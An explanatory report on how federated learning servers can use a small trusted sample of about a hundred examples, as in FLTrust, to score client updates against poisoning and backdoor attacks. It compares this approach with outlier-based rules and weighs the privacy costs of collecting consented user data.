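# Small consented user samples as trusted data for federated learning servers

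## How a federated server scores updates against a trusted sample

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate phones or in many separate hospitals and companies. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the name and the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their leading examples were the phone keyboard and the photo album. What people type is excellent training data for a model that predicts the next word, but it includes passwords and private messages, so the phone does the training and the text is not copied to a data centre. Each client (a participating device or organisation) uses its own data to compute how the model's parameters should change, and sends the server only that change, called its update. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists Google's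 Gboard keyboard, the Chinese bank WeBank and a group of more than ten pharmaceutical companies among the early users.

A federated server never sees its clients' data, so it cannot check what an update came from. An attacker who controls some of the clients can exploit this by sending updates designed to spoil the model, which is called poisoning. One family of defences has the server hold a small, clean, labelled sample and score every incoming update against it. FLTrust, by Cao and colleagues, is the best known, and its standard sample had only a hundred examples. An operator could plausibly ask its users for that many. Whether users' examples would work depends on how the server uses them.

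### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters, w. Each chosen client i starts from w and takes some steps of stochastic gradient descent on its own data, which means adjusting the parameters, one small batch of examples at a time, in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch. The client ends up with its own version of the model, wᵢ, and its update is the difference:

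gᵢ = wᵢ − w

An update is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, and even a small network for reading handwritten digits in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 199,210 of them. It helps to picture the list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The arrow's direction is the way the model should move according to this client's data, and its length is how far. The server combines all the arrows into one, g, and moves the model along it:

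w ← w + α·g

where α is a step size that the server sets. Then the next round begins.

Under plain averaging, which McMahan and colleagues named FederatedAveraging and most people now shorten to FedAvg, the combined update is

g = (n₁/N)·g₁ + (n₂/N)·g₂ + … + (nₖ/N)·gₖ

with nᵢ the number of examples on client i, k the number of clients and N the total number of examples. A client with more data counts for more. The clients' data are usually non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs from one client to another. One person texts mainly in Spanish, another photographs little except a dog, and no single client's data look like the whole. FedAvg copes with this tolerably well as long as everybody is honest.

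*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves in one line of arithmetic that a single malicious client can force any weighted average of updates to any value it likes. Suppose a model has two parameters and ten clients that count equally. Nine honest clients each send (3, 4). The attacker wants the model to move the opposite way, so its client sends (−57, −76). The ten updates add up to (−30, −40), and the average is (−3, −4).

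An attacker has to know what the other clients sent to hit a target exactly, but it can do plenty of harm without knowing. In the "scaling attack" that Cao and colleagues test, each malicious client multiplies its poisoned update by the number of clients, so that averaging no longer dilutes it. The harm may also go unnoticed. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) planted a backdoor in a sketch-recognition model that ten clients were training under FedAvg, using a small pixel pattern that makes the model give an answer of the attacker's choosing. The pattern worked 21.9% of the time with three malicious clients and 31.3% with five. Accuracy on ordinary sketches fell by less than one percentage point, so an operator watching only that figure would have had little reason to worry.

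### Rules that compare clients with one another

The older remedy is to replace the average with a rule that discounts outliers. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers the server is meant to tolerate. It then adopts the update with the lowest total. Their guarantee requires n > 2f + 2. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values the clients sent. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Yin and colleagues proved that under these rules the attackers' influence stays bounded and grows in proportion to their share of the clients, assuming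 every honest machine draws its data from the same distribution.

All three rules rely on honest updates lying close together and malicious ones lying apart, but an attacker can make malicious updates resemble honest ones. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) treated the attack as an optimisation problem. In each round, the attacker looks for the updates that, under the server's rule, push the merged model furthest against the direction it would otherwise take. Each push may be small, but the effects accumulate. On handwritten digits, the attack raised the error rate under Krum from 0.11 to 0.75. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) tested six other attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 9 of 25 clients malicious.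 The median, the trimmed mean and Krum each fell to about 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, under at least one attack.

Honest clients' updates can lie far from their mean even when no attacker is present. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which about half the clients hold the value +1 and the rest hold −1. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1 because no client is near the mean. In the paper's experiment with 20 honest clients, unevenly sized classes and non-IID data, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. Attackers can make this worse by copying an honest client. When 5 of 25 clients repeatedly duplicated one honest client's update, Krum's accuracy fell to 37%, and no filter could have distinguished the copies from the original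 because they were identical.

Comparing clients with one another can still work. Karimireddy and colleagues largely repair the old rules by first averaging the updates in small random groups. In Shome and Eiers's tests, DnC, a rule that looks for suspicious directions among the updates, stayed between 51% and 60% on CIFAR-10 under all six attacks, and their own method did about as well. But DnC had to be given the number of attackers or a good upper bound on it, a requirement that *PoCQ* (2026) also criticizes in Krum and the trimmed mean. Shome and Eiers's method doesn't need that number, but it does need an honest majority, and a server has no obvious way to confirm that it has one. Gong points out in *Secure Federated Learning* that an attacker can register fake clients, possibly a great many.

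### FLTrust step by step

Gong, one of FLTrust's designers, says the underlying problem is that "every client could be malicious." A server with no data of its own to compare updates against can at best follow the majority. FLTrust gives the server a trusted sample for that comparison. The approach has since become a line of research, which *GuardFed* (2025) describes as a new paradigm and credits with more resilience than purely statistical rules.

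The operator first collects the root dataset, D₀, a small set of labelled examples that it has good reason to believe are clean. In each round the server sends out w as usual, and while the clients train on their data, the server trains on D₀. It starts from the same w and uses the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps as the clients. The result is the reference update:

g₀ = w₀ − w

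where w₀ is the version of the model the server arrives at. In other words, g₀ is what an honest client would have sent if its data had been the root dataset.

The server then measures how far each client's update points the same way as the reference update, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cᵢ = (gᵢ · g₀) / (‖gᵢ‖ × ‖g₀‖)

The dot in the numerator is the inner product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results), and the double bars denote an update's length. The cosine is 1 when the two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. It doesn't depend on length, so a client can't raise its score by scaling up its update.

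Negative values become zero. The trust score of client i is

TSᵢ = max(0, cᵢ)

and any client whose update points more than 90 degrees away from the reference update drops out for that round. (Machine-learning papers write this as ReLU(cᵢ), after a function common in neural networks.)

Next the server rescales every update to the length of the reference update, leaving its direction alone:

ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) × gᵢ

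Finally it averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score, and moves the model:

g = (TS₁·ḡ₁ + TS₂·ḡ₂ + … + TSₙ·ḡₙ) / (TS₁ + TS₂ + … + TSₙ)

w ← w + α·g

If every score is zero the formula divides by zero, so the server needs a separate rule for such a round.

Two parameters are enough to see it work. Let the reference update be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let three clients respond.

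| Client | Update sent | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) | 62% |
| B | (−30, −40) | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) | 0% |
| C | (10, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (5, 0) | 38% |

For client A the inner product is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25. Client B points exactly backwards and scores nothing. Client C's inner product is 30 and its length is 10, so its cosine is 30/50, and rescaling halves it. The combined update is

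g = (0.96 × (4, 3) + 0.6 × (5, 0)) / 1.56 ≈ (4.38, 1.85)

An equal-weight average of what the three clients sent would have been about (−5.3, −12.3), which is client B's doing almost entirely.

Clipping keeps negative scores from making the combined update too large. In the same example, if the server kept B's score of −1, the minus sign would reverse B's update, but the scores in the denominator would add up to 0.56 instead of 1.56. The combined update would then be roughly (17.6, 12.3), more than four times as long as the reference update. When Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust without clipping on non-IID handwritten digits, the error rate rose from 0.05 to 0.28 with no attack, and to 0.90 or more under each of the five attacks.

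Rescaling stops a client from gaining influence by sending a longer update. Client C could have sent (10,000, 0) and it would still have gone into the average as (5, 0). Without this step, the scaling attack drove the error rate to 0.94 in the same experiments. Rescaling also stretches short updates, on the theory that these tend to come from honest clients. The evidence for stretching them is thin, since a version that only shrank long updates did worse by at most 0.01.

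Since every rescaled update in the average has the same length as the reference update g₀, the average can never be longer than g₀. An attacker can still change the average's direction, but only to a limited extent. If a malicious client sends an update at an angle θ to the reference update, its score is cos θ, and the part of its rescaled update perpendicular to the reference has length ‖g₀‖ × sin θ. Its sideways push, before the server divides by the sum of the scores, is therefore ‖g₀‖ × cos θ × sin θ. This is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals half the length of g₀. At larger angles the push shrinks, because the score falls faster than the perpendicular part grows.

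Client C's update is about 53 degrees from the reference, close to the worst case. With client A alone, the combined update would have been about 16 degrees off the reference, and C widens that to about 30. C could be an attacker who chose the angle for this effect, but could just as well be an honest person with unusual data, and the score is 0.6 either way. The server judges updates only by the root dataset, so that score is sensible only because the reference, (3, 4), is roughly the right direction for the whole population.

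The server leaves the reference update out of the average. Cao and colleagues tested a version that included it with a trust score of 1, and the error rate rose slightly without an attack and reached 0.94 under an attack tailored to FLTrust. They attributed the harm to the sample being small and possibly unlike the clients' data, so that giving it full weight reduces the influence of honest clients. Training on the hundred examples alone also worked poorly, with an error rate of 0.21. The root dataset is therefore useful for scoring client updates but hardly at all for training, which is why it can be small.

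Like the older rules, FLTrust requires someone to be able to read every client's update separately, a drawback that *PoCQ* notes for all of them. It doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers or an honest majority, though Perifanis and Pavlidis found that it gave no protection once every client was malicious. It also catches updates that some other rules accept. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), a study of sensor data from water systems, four of seven aggregation rules accepted 73 to 100% of the updates trained on falsified readings, while FLTrust accepted 8 to 11%.

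### Who could supply the root dataset

Cao and colleagues suggest collecting the trusted sample from the operator's own staff or from paid annotators, such as people hired to label images of digits. As an example of using staff, they cite Google, which enlisted employees to type with Gboard. Perifanis and Pavlidis add that companies which train a model centrally before releasing it to clients can hold back some of the data from that earlier stage. They held back 1,000 labelled sketches, 100 per class.

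The remaining possible source of trusted data is users, who can contribute in two ways. Volunteers can produce examples for the purpose by typing set passages or photographing set objects. Users can also agree to share some of the data they already generate with the server for a stated purpose, which yields an opt-in sample. For some tasks, opt-in data needs no annotator. McMahan and colleagues observe that typed text already contains the labels for next-word prediction, because the correct answer is the word the user typed next. A photograph of a skin lesion doesn't include a diagnosis, so the operator would need someone other than the users to label it.

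Cao and colleagues used none of these people in the FLTrust experiments. They built their default root dataset by drawing examples uniformly at random from the clients' pooled training data and removing them from the clients. In practice, that would be an opt-in sample in which everyone consents and the operator picks at random. Any real supplier will fall short of that on at least one of three requirements.

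The root dataset has to be clean. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons it, which could happen through data scraped from the internet or a malicious insider. They suggest having employees generate and label the examples. Collecting them from users instead brings back the risk of poisoning, because an attacker who can register fake clients can presumably also register fake volunteers, and a sample of a hundred can tolerate few bad entries.

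The trusted sample must also be representative. If the reference update doesn't point in roughly the same direction as an update from the whole population's data, honest clients will score low, and an attacker whose update aligns with the reference will score high. Cao and colleagues found that the method tolerates some skew in the sample but fails badly when the skew is large. Employees are the easiest suppliers to vet, but they may well type differently from other users.

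The operator also has to obtain the trusted sample lawfully. The algorithm works either way, but much of the case for federated learning depends on this. McMahan and colleagues present the method as an application of data minimisation, the principle that a service should collect no more data than it needs, and in their design a client's training data never go to the server. An operator that uploads even a hundred users' examples makes an exception to that, and needs those users' consent, or some other legal ground, for this particular use.

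## The case for collecting about a hundred trusted examples

Supporters of a root dataset think the exception is worth making because they see no other way to tell honest clients from malicious ones. Cao and colleagues trace the failures of Krum, the median and the trimmed mean to the lack of a "root of trust".

Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, give a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose a quarter of the clients are honest. The attackers can divide their own updates into three groups, each as large and as tightly packed as the honest group. The server can then list four candidates for the true average, but it can't tell from the updates which is correct. A small amount of clean data is enough to choose between them. The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates,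 so going from four candidates to sixteen roughly doubles it.

Attackers have also become better at passing for honest clients. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) had malicious clients report to a coordinating server, which simulated the operator's defence and adjusted the poisoned updates to get past it. They tested the attack on MUD-HoG, a defence that looks for suspicious patterns in each client's past updates. Accuracy on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, fell from 92.62% to 9.22%.

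The other half of the case is that a hundred examples take little work to collect and use. Cao and colleagues argue that an operator can usually collect and label that many by hand. The sample may not have to grow with the number of clients. They varied that number from 50 to 400, with a fifth of the clients malicious each time, and FLTrust's error rate stayed close to that of FedAvg without an attack. A phone keyboard has millions of clients, though, so this is only early evidence. The clients do no extra work, and the server trains one more small model per round. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch-recognition experiments, that lengthened a 50-round run by 6.4%.

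### The Gboard precedent

Cao and colleagues give one real-world precedent, in which Google employees typed with Gboard to supply a root dataset for next-word prediction. Their source is a Google blog post, *Federated Learning* by McMahan and Ramage (2017), which doesn't mention employees or a trusted sample. It describes a test in which phones recorded whether users clicked on search suggestions. McMahan and Ramage hope to improve the keyboard's language models later, and they tell developers to get used to training and evaluating models without seeing or labelling the raw data. They also announce a cryptographic protocol that lets the server decrypt only the average of hundreds or thousands of updates. FLTrust could not score individual updates under that protocol.

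Google may still have used its staff in this way, but the cited post is not evidence that it did. The closest documented practice is in *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), Google's paper on the same search suggestions. Google's engineers checked that the model learned as intended by testing it on synthetic data and "a handful" of realistic examples, some that they had written themselves and some that people had donated. The server then averaged the clients' updates without scoring them.

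### FLTrust's main experiment

The evidence for a hundred examples comes from simulations, mainly those by Cao and colleagues. They used six datasets and drew 100 trusted examples at random from each. Most datasets were divided among 100 clients, but a set of tissue images from cancer patients (CH-MNIST) had 40, and a set of phone-sensor recordings had 30, one for each person recorded. A fifth of the clients were malicious. For most of the image sets, they made the clients' data uneven by sending half of each class to one group of clients and spreading the rest over the other groups.

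The FLTrust paper tests five attacks. Label flipping trains on wrong labels. Fang and colleagues optimised the Krum attack against Krum and the Trim attack against the median and the trimmed mean. The scaling attack enlarges updates that carry a backdoor. The adaptive attack targets FLTrust, and its attacker knows every honest update, the reference update and all the scores. FLTrust ignores an update's length, so the attacker chooses only directions. The attacker tries small random changes to each malicious direction and moves towards those that push the combined update furthest off course.

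The table shows the share of test examples that the final model got wrong. The first column of figures is the target, which is the error rate of plain averaging with no attackers. The other columns show the error rates for FLTrust.

| Data | FedAvg, no attack | No attack | Label flipping | Krum attack | Trim attack | Scaling attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even split | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
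| MNIST, uneven split | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phone sensors | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

FLTrust's error rate is never more than 0.04 above the target, and the scaling attack's backdoor worked at most 3% of the time. Under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, FLTrust had an error rate of 0.20, compared with 0.90 for FedAvg, 0.82 for the median, 0.69 for the trimmed mean and 0.58 for Krum. Krum and the trimmed mean did worse than FLTrust even though they were given the exact number of malicious clients.

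The gap isn't always that wide. On the phone-sensor data, FedAvg had a slightly lower error rate than FLTrust under the adaptive attack (0.04 against 0.05), though the Trim attack raised FedAvg's to 0.32. This dataset most resembles a real deployment because its clients are actual people with their own habits, so FLTrust's low error rates on it are encouraging. But the root examples were drawn at random from those same people's recordings.

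FLTrust also withstood much larger shares of malicious clients than the other methods. On unevenly split MNIST, Cao and colleagues report that its error rate stayed close to that of FedAvg without an attack until 90% of the clients were malicious. Krum failed at 10% under the attack designed for it, and the median and the trimmed mean failed by 40%. The paper is less clear about the adaptive attack. One passage includes it in the 90% result, but another gives the limit on the same data only as "over 40%". Across the six datasets, the second passage gives limits between about 40% and 60%. The abstract gives the same range, which is the safer one to rely on.

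There is a proof as well, which bounds FLTrust's error for any number of malicious clients. It assumes that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution, and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy the second condition. Even where both hold, the error that remains after long training is roughly proportional to

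√(d / |D₀|)

where d is the number of parameters and |D₀| the number of root examples. With 100,000 parameters and 100 examples the ratio under the root is 1,000, so the guarantee is weak. Zhao and Wan make this complaint about several earlier methods that rely on clean data, whose guarantees are hardly better than those for training on the clean data alone.

### Why scoring takes less data than training

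Scoring with a hundred examples works far better than training on them (an error rate of 0.05 against 0.21 on unevenly split MNIST), and a simplified calculation shows how this can happen. It treats each honest update as the sum of two parts. The first is common to all clients, has length 1 and points in the right direction for the model. The second is noise from that client's particular data, with length 1.2, at right angles to the common part and to every other client's noise. (Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles.) The reference update has the same two parts, so it points about 50 degrees away from the right direction, and a model that follows it alone will learn badly. But its cosine is 1/(1 + 1.2²), or about 0.41, with an honest client's update and about 0 with an unrelated one, which is enough to separate them. When the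 server averages eighty honest updates, the noise shrinks by a factor of √80 and the result is only about 8 degrees off.

Perifanis and Pavlidis recorded scores of about this size. With 1,000 root examples, honest clients averaged 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. The malicious scores were well above zero because most of those clients' data were clean. FLTrust never excluded anyone, but it reduced the malicious clients' share of the weight from 34% to 18% when three of the ten clients were malicious, and from 50% to 27% when five were. It cut the backdoor's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8% with three malicious clients and from 31.3% to 4.0% with five, with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary sketches. The success rate fell by more than the weight did, so Perifanis and Pavlidis infer that rescaling the updates also helped. With five malicious clients, the rate was still rising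 when training stopped, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds, so they describe the backdoor as slowed and not eliminated.

If much of FLTrust's robustness comes from averaging, it should need many honest clients in each round. *FoggyTrust* (2026) offers some support for this. It describes a version of FLTrust that scores clients in separate groups of ten. The change helped against directly falsified updates but not against label flipping on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper's explanation is that wrong labels produce plausible, mutually consistent updates, and that a group of ten tolerates fewer scoring errors than a pool of a hundred.

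The same calculation partly explains why the reference update does harm when the server adds it to the average with a score of 1. The update would count for as much as two or three honest clients while pointing well away from the right direction. That fits the small increases on unevenly split MNIST, where the error rate rose from 0.05 to 0.07 without an attack and to between 0.08 and 0.10 under the four standard attacks. One extra update among a hundred is a less plausible explanation for the error rate of 0.94 under the adaptive attack.

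Using the sample for scoring doesn't guarantee success either. Fang and colleagues had earlier used a clean dataset to identify and remove suspicious updates, and found that this often failed.

### Reputation scores

Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020), in *ByGARS*, developed a similar idea in which the server remembers how each client has behaved. Every client has a reputation score q, which starts at zero. In the faster of their two versions, the server revises it each round by the rule

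q ← (1 − a)·q + a·(h · h₀)

where h is the client's update, h₀ is the update computed from the clean data and a is a small number that sets how quickly old behaviour fades. The slower version takes a trial step using the current scores, measures the error on the clean data, and adjusts the scores to reduce it.

When a client's score is negative in ByGARS, the server subtracts that client's update instead of adding it, so a client that always sends its update reversed becomes useful again. In one test on CIFAR-10, all eight clients did this, and the model still learned about as well as it did with no attack. Negative scores ruined FLTrust's results, but they can't inflate the combined update in the same way in ByGARS, which doesn't divide by the sum of the scores as FLTrust does.

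ByGARS did worse against a known attack that shifts malicious updates only slightly, so that they stay within the normal spread of honest ones. When four of the eight clients used this attack, the slower version of ByGARS lost some accuracy and the faster one failed. The convergence proof assumes that each attacker multiplies its honest update by a random factor whose distribution never changes, so it doesn't cover an attacker who earns a good reputation and then switches tactics.

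The clean data in these experiments were 250 examples chosen at random from the training set, and Regatti and colleagues assume that such data follow the same distribution as the clients' data. They think a small clean sample is easy to get, and suggest using public datasets, earlier data leaks that are now public, or data that clients volunteer. Leaked data would be a poor choice for an operator whose main selling point is privacy. They don't test volunteered data, the option this report considers.

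### Semi-verified estimation

Zhao and Wan's own method uses the clean examples more sparingly. It treats the clients' updates as a large untrusted sample and the clean data as a small trusted one, and estimates the true average from both, a problem known as semi-verified mean estimation. The server finds the directions in which the updates spread out most, since attackers who drag the average somewhere have to stretch the data that way. It removes updates that lie far out in those directions, and repeats this until only a few directions of wide spread remain. The final estimate is

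μ̂ = P·μ(A) + (I − P)·μ(S)

where μ(A) is the average from the clean examples, μ(S) is the average of the surviving updates, and P picks out the few directions still in dispute. The clean data settle those directions and the clients settle all the others.

The clean data's contribution to the error therefore depends on the number of disputed directions, which can be a few dozen, and not on the number of parameters. The guarantee for federated training requires at least 2·ln(mT/δ) clean examples, where m is the number of clients, T is the number of rounds and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 500 clients, 1,000 rounds and a 5% failure probability, the minimum is 33 examples.

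In the linear regression experiments, 350 of 500 clients were malicious and the server held 50 clean examples. With 25 parameters, two older ways of using clean data worked about as well as Zhao and Wan's method. With 100 or more, only the new method still converged properly. It also performed better on MNIST. But the attackers in the regression test only sent random noise, and Zhao and Wan didn't compare their method with FLTrust. They also acknowledge having no satisfactory bound for models with many more parameters than clients, as most neural networks have.

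The guarantee assumes that the clean sample follows the same distribution as the clients' data and that the attacker doesn't know what is in it. An attacker who knew the sample's average could reflect half of the updates through that point. The two groups of updates would then lie at equal distances on either side of it, so the server couldn't use the average to choose between them.

An attacker who volunteers for the sample learns part of it, whereas an operator can more easily keep its employees' examples secret. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice, because the adaptive attacker in FLTrust knew the reference update exactly and still did little damage.

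### Attacks since FLTrust

That adaptive attack was planned only one round at a time, and Cao and colleagues conceded that stronger ones might exist. Two of FLTrust's designers later helped build one, described in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024). They noticed that existing attacks partly cancel themselves out, pushing a parameter up in one round and down in the next. In their attack, PoisonedFL, the attacker chooses a random direction at the start and pushes the model that way in every round. If the model stops moving as intended, the attacker concludes that the server is filtering out the malicious updates and pushes less hard. The attacker needs no knowledge of the defence, only fake clients and the models that the server sends them.

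Xie and colleagues report that PoisonedFL broke eight defences, including FLTrust, and in many cases reduced the model to guessing. They also point out that the guarantees behind such defences limit how far an attacker can move the parameters, but don't rule out a large rise in the error rate.

Evidence from 2026 is more favourable. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) found that a trusted root dataset can help the server withstand poisoning, though they object to it on principle. Their attack also requires no knowledge of the defence. However, *KeTS* (2025), which ranks FLTrust among the best existing defences, calls it vulnerable when clients' data vary widely and the root dataset doesn't resemble them.

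Some recent designs use considerably more than a hundred examples. The network intrusion detection system in *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) uses a clean root dataset of at least 1,024. The server trains a model on these examples, compares each client's model with it, and measures the accuracy of each client's model on the same examples.

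## The case for keeping all user data off the server

Mouri and colleagues object on principle that a root dataset breaks a basic rule of federated learning: the server must not store any client data.

One argument for keeping all user data off the server is that an exception could contradict what operators have told their users. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's system as training on typed text while keeping the text on each user's device. An opt-in sample would make that description untrue for the users who joined it. A rule without exceptions is also easier to check, because an outside researcher who finds any raw text leaving a phone has found a breach. If some text leaves with permission, the researcher would also need to know what happens to it on the server, which only the operator can inspect.

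The sample could also be stolen from the server. FLTrust uses it to compute a new reference update in every round, so the server has to keep the examples throughout training. According to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Google typically trains a Gboard language model for several thousand rounds before deploying it. A leak would expose the volunteers' text. It could also help attackers, since defences such as Zhao and Wan's assume that the clean sample stays secret.

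Others doubt that operators can easily get such a sample. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) say in *FL-OA* that privacy concerns and regulation make it difficult. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) counts separate validation data on the server among the strong assumptions behind existing defences.

### GShield and its attack-free rounds

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that needs no clean data. The server treats every client as honest for the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds and uses those rounds to learn what honest updates look like.

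In each of these "safe rounds", the server takes the part of every update that belongs to the model's last layer and computes the cosines between clients. A standard clustering method splits the clients into two groups, and the server treats the larger, denser one as normal. It trains the model on that group alone and records the mean and standard deviation of the group's similarity scores. At the end of the phase it averages these figures over the safe rounds to get a baseline, μ and σ. From then on it computes, for each client's similarity score sᵢ,

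dᵢ = |sᵢ − μ| / σ

and discards the update if dᵢ exceeds a cutoff. With μ = 0.6, σ = 0.1 and a cutoff of 2, for example, the server would accept scores between 0.4 and 0.8. The test works in both directions, so it can also reject updates that are suspiciously alike.

Sameera and colleagues simulated 50 clients with non-IID data, half of whom took part in each round. Malicious clients relabelled examples of one class as another, and the main measure was the share of the targeted class that the final model still recognised. With a quarter of the clients malicious and five safe rounds, GShield scored 92% on pictures of clothing and 98% on handwritten digits, compared with 89% and 87% for the best of four older defences. The gap was far wider on one of two network-traffic datasets, where GShield scored 77%, while Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME (which filters out updates that lie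 unusually far from the current model) all scored less than 1%.

These are good results, but GShield needs an initial period without attackers instead of clean data. In the experiments, attackers joined only after this period. An attacker who registered fake clients before training started would help set the baseline, and with enough of them could form the dense group that the server treats as normal. An operator who can guarantee fifteen rounds of honest clients presumably knows some people it can trust, and could ask them for a hundred examples instead.

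Sameera and colleagues tested GShield only against label flipping. They left backdoors, colluding attackers and attackers who adapt to the defence for future work, and they didn't compare GShield with FLTrust.

### What refusing the sample costs

Mouri and colleagues' experiments give a better idea of what a server loses without trusted data, because they included both FLTrust and nine rules that use no such data. Their attack, XFED, needs no communication between the compromised devices. Each device computes an honest update from its own data, then pushes it in a harmful direction. It bases the size of the push on how far the shared model has moved in recent rounds, so that the result stays within the normal spread of honest updates.

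The experiments used six datasets, usually with 20% of the clients malicious. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each defence lost under the stronger of XFED's two versions. Multi-Krum is a form of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring updates, and FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar to one another.

| Data and number of clients | FLTrust | Multi-Krum | Median | FoolsGold | FLAME |
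|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 7.35 | 12.50 | 12.21 | 36.11 | 79.24 |
| Shopping records, 100 | 8.83 | 17.48 | 36.31 | 56.01 | 52.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 40 | 3.50 | 10.20 | 20.22 | 10.22 | 44.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 8.77 | 21.93 | 26.12 | 53.56 | 67.53 |
| Phone sensors, 30 | 1.82 | 10.46 | 12.20 | 6.81 | 56.24 |
| Handwritten characters, 50,000 | 1.81 | 15.56 | 14.35 | 10.10 | 68.00 |

FLAME performs so badly because it filters out outliers, and XFED's updates are crafted to avoid being outliers. FLTrust instead checks whether an update points in a similar direction to one the server computes from its own trusted data.

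Multi-Krum is the fairest comparison, since Mouri and colleagues recommend it to operators who have no root dataset. Across the eight settings of their main comparison, it lost 5 to 16 points more than FLTrust under this attack. FLTrust wasn't the best defence against every attack they tried, but its largest loss under any of them was about 12 points, compared with about 23 for Multi-Krum.

The figures overstate FLTrust's advantage in two ways. They show how much accuracy each defence lost relative to its own accuracy without an attack, and FLTrust sometimes started lower. On CIFAR-10 it reached 80.2% with no attackers, compared with 86.5% for plain averaging. In one of the eight settings, FoolsGold lost slightly more accuracy than FLTrust but was still more accurate under attack, at 67.8% compared with 65.5%. FLTrust also had an ideal root dataset of 100 examples drawn at random from the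 training data, with equal numbers from each class. In a separate test, Mouri and colleagues found that FLTrust did worse as the sample became more skewed. An operator relying on volunteers should expect a smaller advantage than the table shows.

The case for doing without the sample also depends on how likely such an attack is. In a system with a million clients, an attacker would have to compromise 200,000 devices to control 20% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that plain averaging protects real deployments well enough. Mouri and colleagues cite that work but disagree, arguing that ordinary malware could infect that many phones and that XFED's copies need no coordination once installed. They also report that controlling 5% of clients was enough for XFED to break FLAME, FoolsGold and three other defences on MNIST. An operator who thinks even 5% is implausible could reasonably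 do without the sample.

Mouri and colleagues don't follow their own rule. They recommend FLTrust wherever a small trusted dataset can be collected, and Multi-Krum otherwise, provided that fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

### Trusted data from people who are not clients

The rule forbids the server from storing client data. A root dataset of examples that employees or paid annotators produce for the purpose contains none, so it doesn't break the promise to users. Volunteers who type assigned passages are a borderline case, because they may well be clients, but the passages aren't messages they wrote to anyone. The objection applies fully only to opt-in samples of data from ordinary use, which are also the samples most likely to resemble what the clients hold.

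FL-OA takes the separation further by giving the root dataset to an outside auditor, so the operator never holds it. In each round, the operator forwards the clients' updates to the auditor, which scores them and returns the results. But the auditor still has to obtain the dataset, and the design relies on legal obligations and concern for its reputation to keep it honest. Every client's update also reaches two organisations instead of one, which increases the privacy risk if updates reveal information about users' data.

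### What updates already reveal

Model updates can reveal a lot about a user's data. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) extracted the next-word model from the Gboard app and showed that a server could recover what someone had typed from that person's update.

The attack exploits the model's last layer, which has one adjustable number, called a bias, for each of the 9,502 words in its vocabulary. Raising a word's bias makes the model more likely to predict that word. The slope of the training error with respect to the bias of word k is

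(p₁ₖ + p₂ₖ + … + p_Tk) − nₖ

where p₁ₖ is the probability that the model gave to word k at the first position in the text, T is the number of positions and nₖ is the number of times the user typed the word. If the user never typed it, nₖ is zero and the slope is positive, so training lowers the bias. If the user did type it, nₖ is at least 1 and usually outweighs the probabilities, so training raises the bias. The server only has to compare the biases before and after and see which way each one moved.

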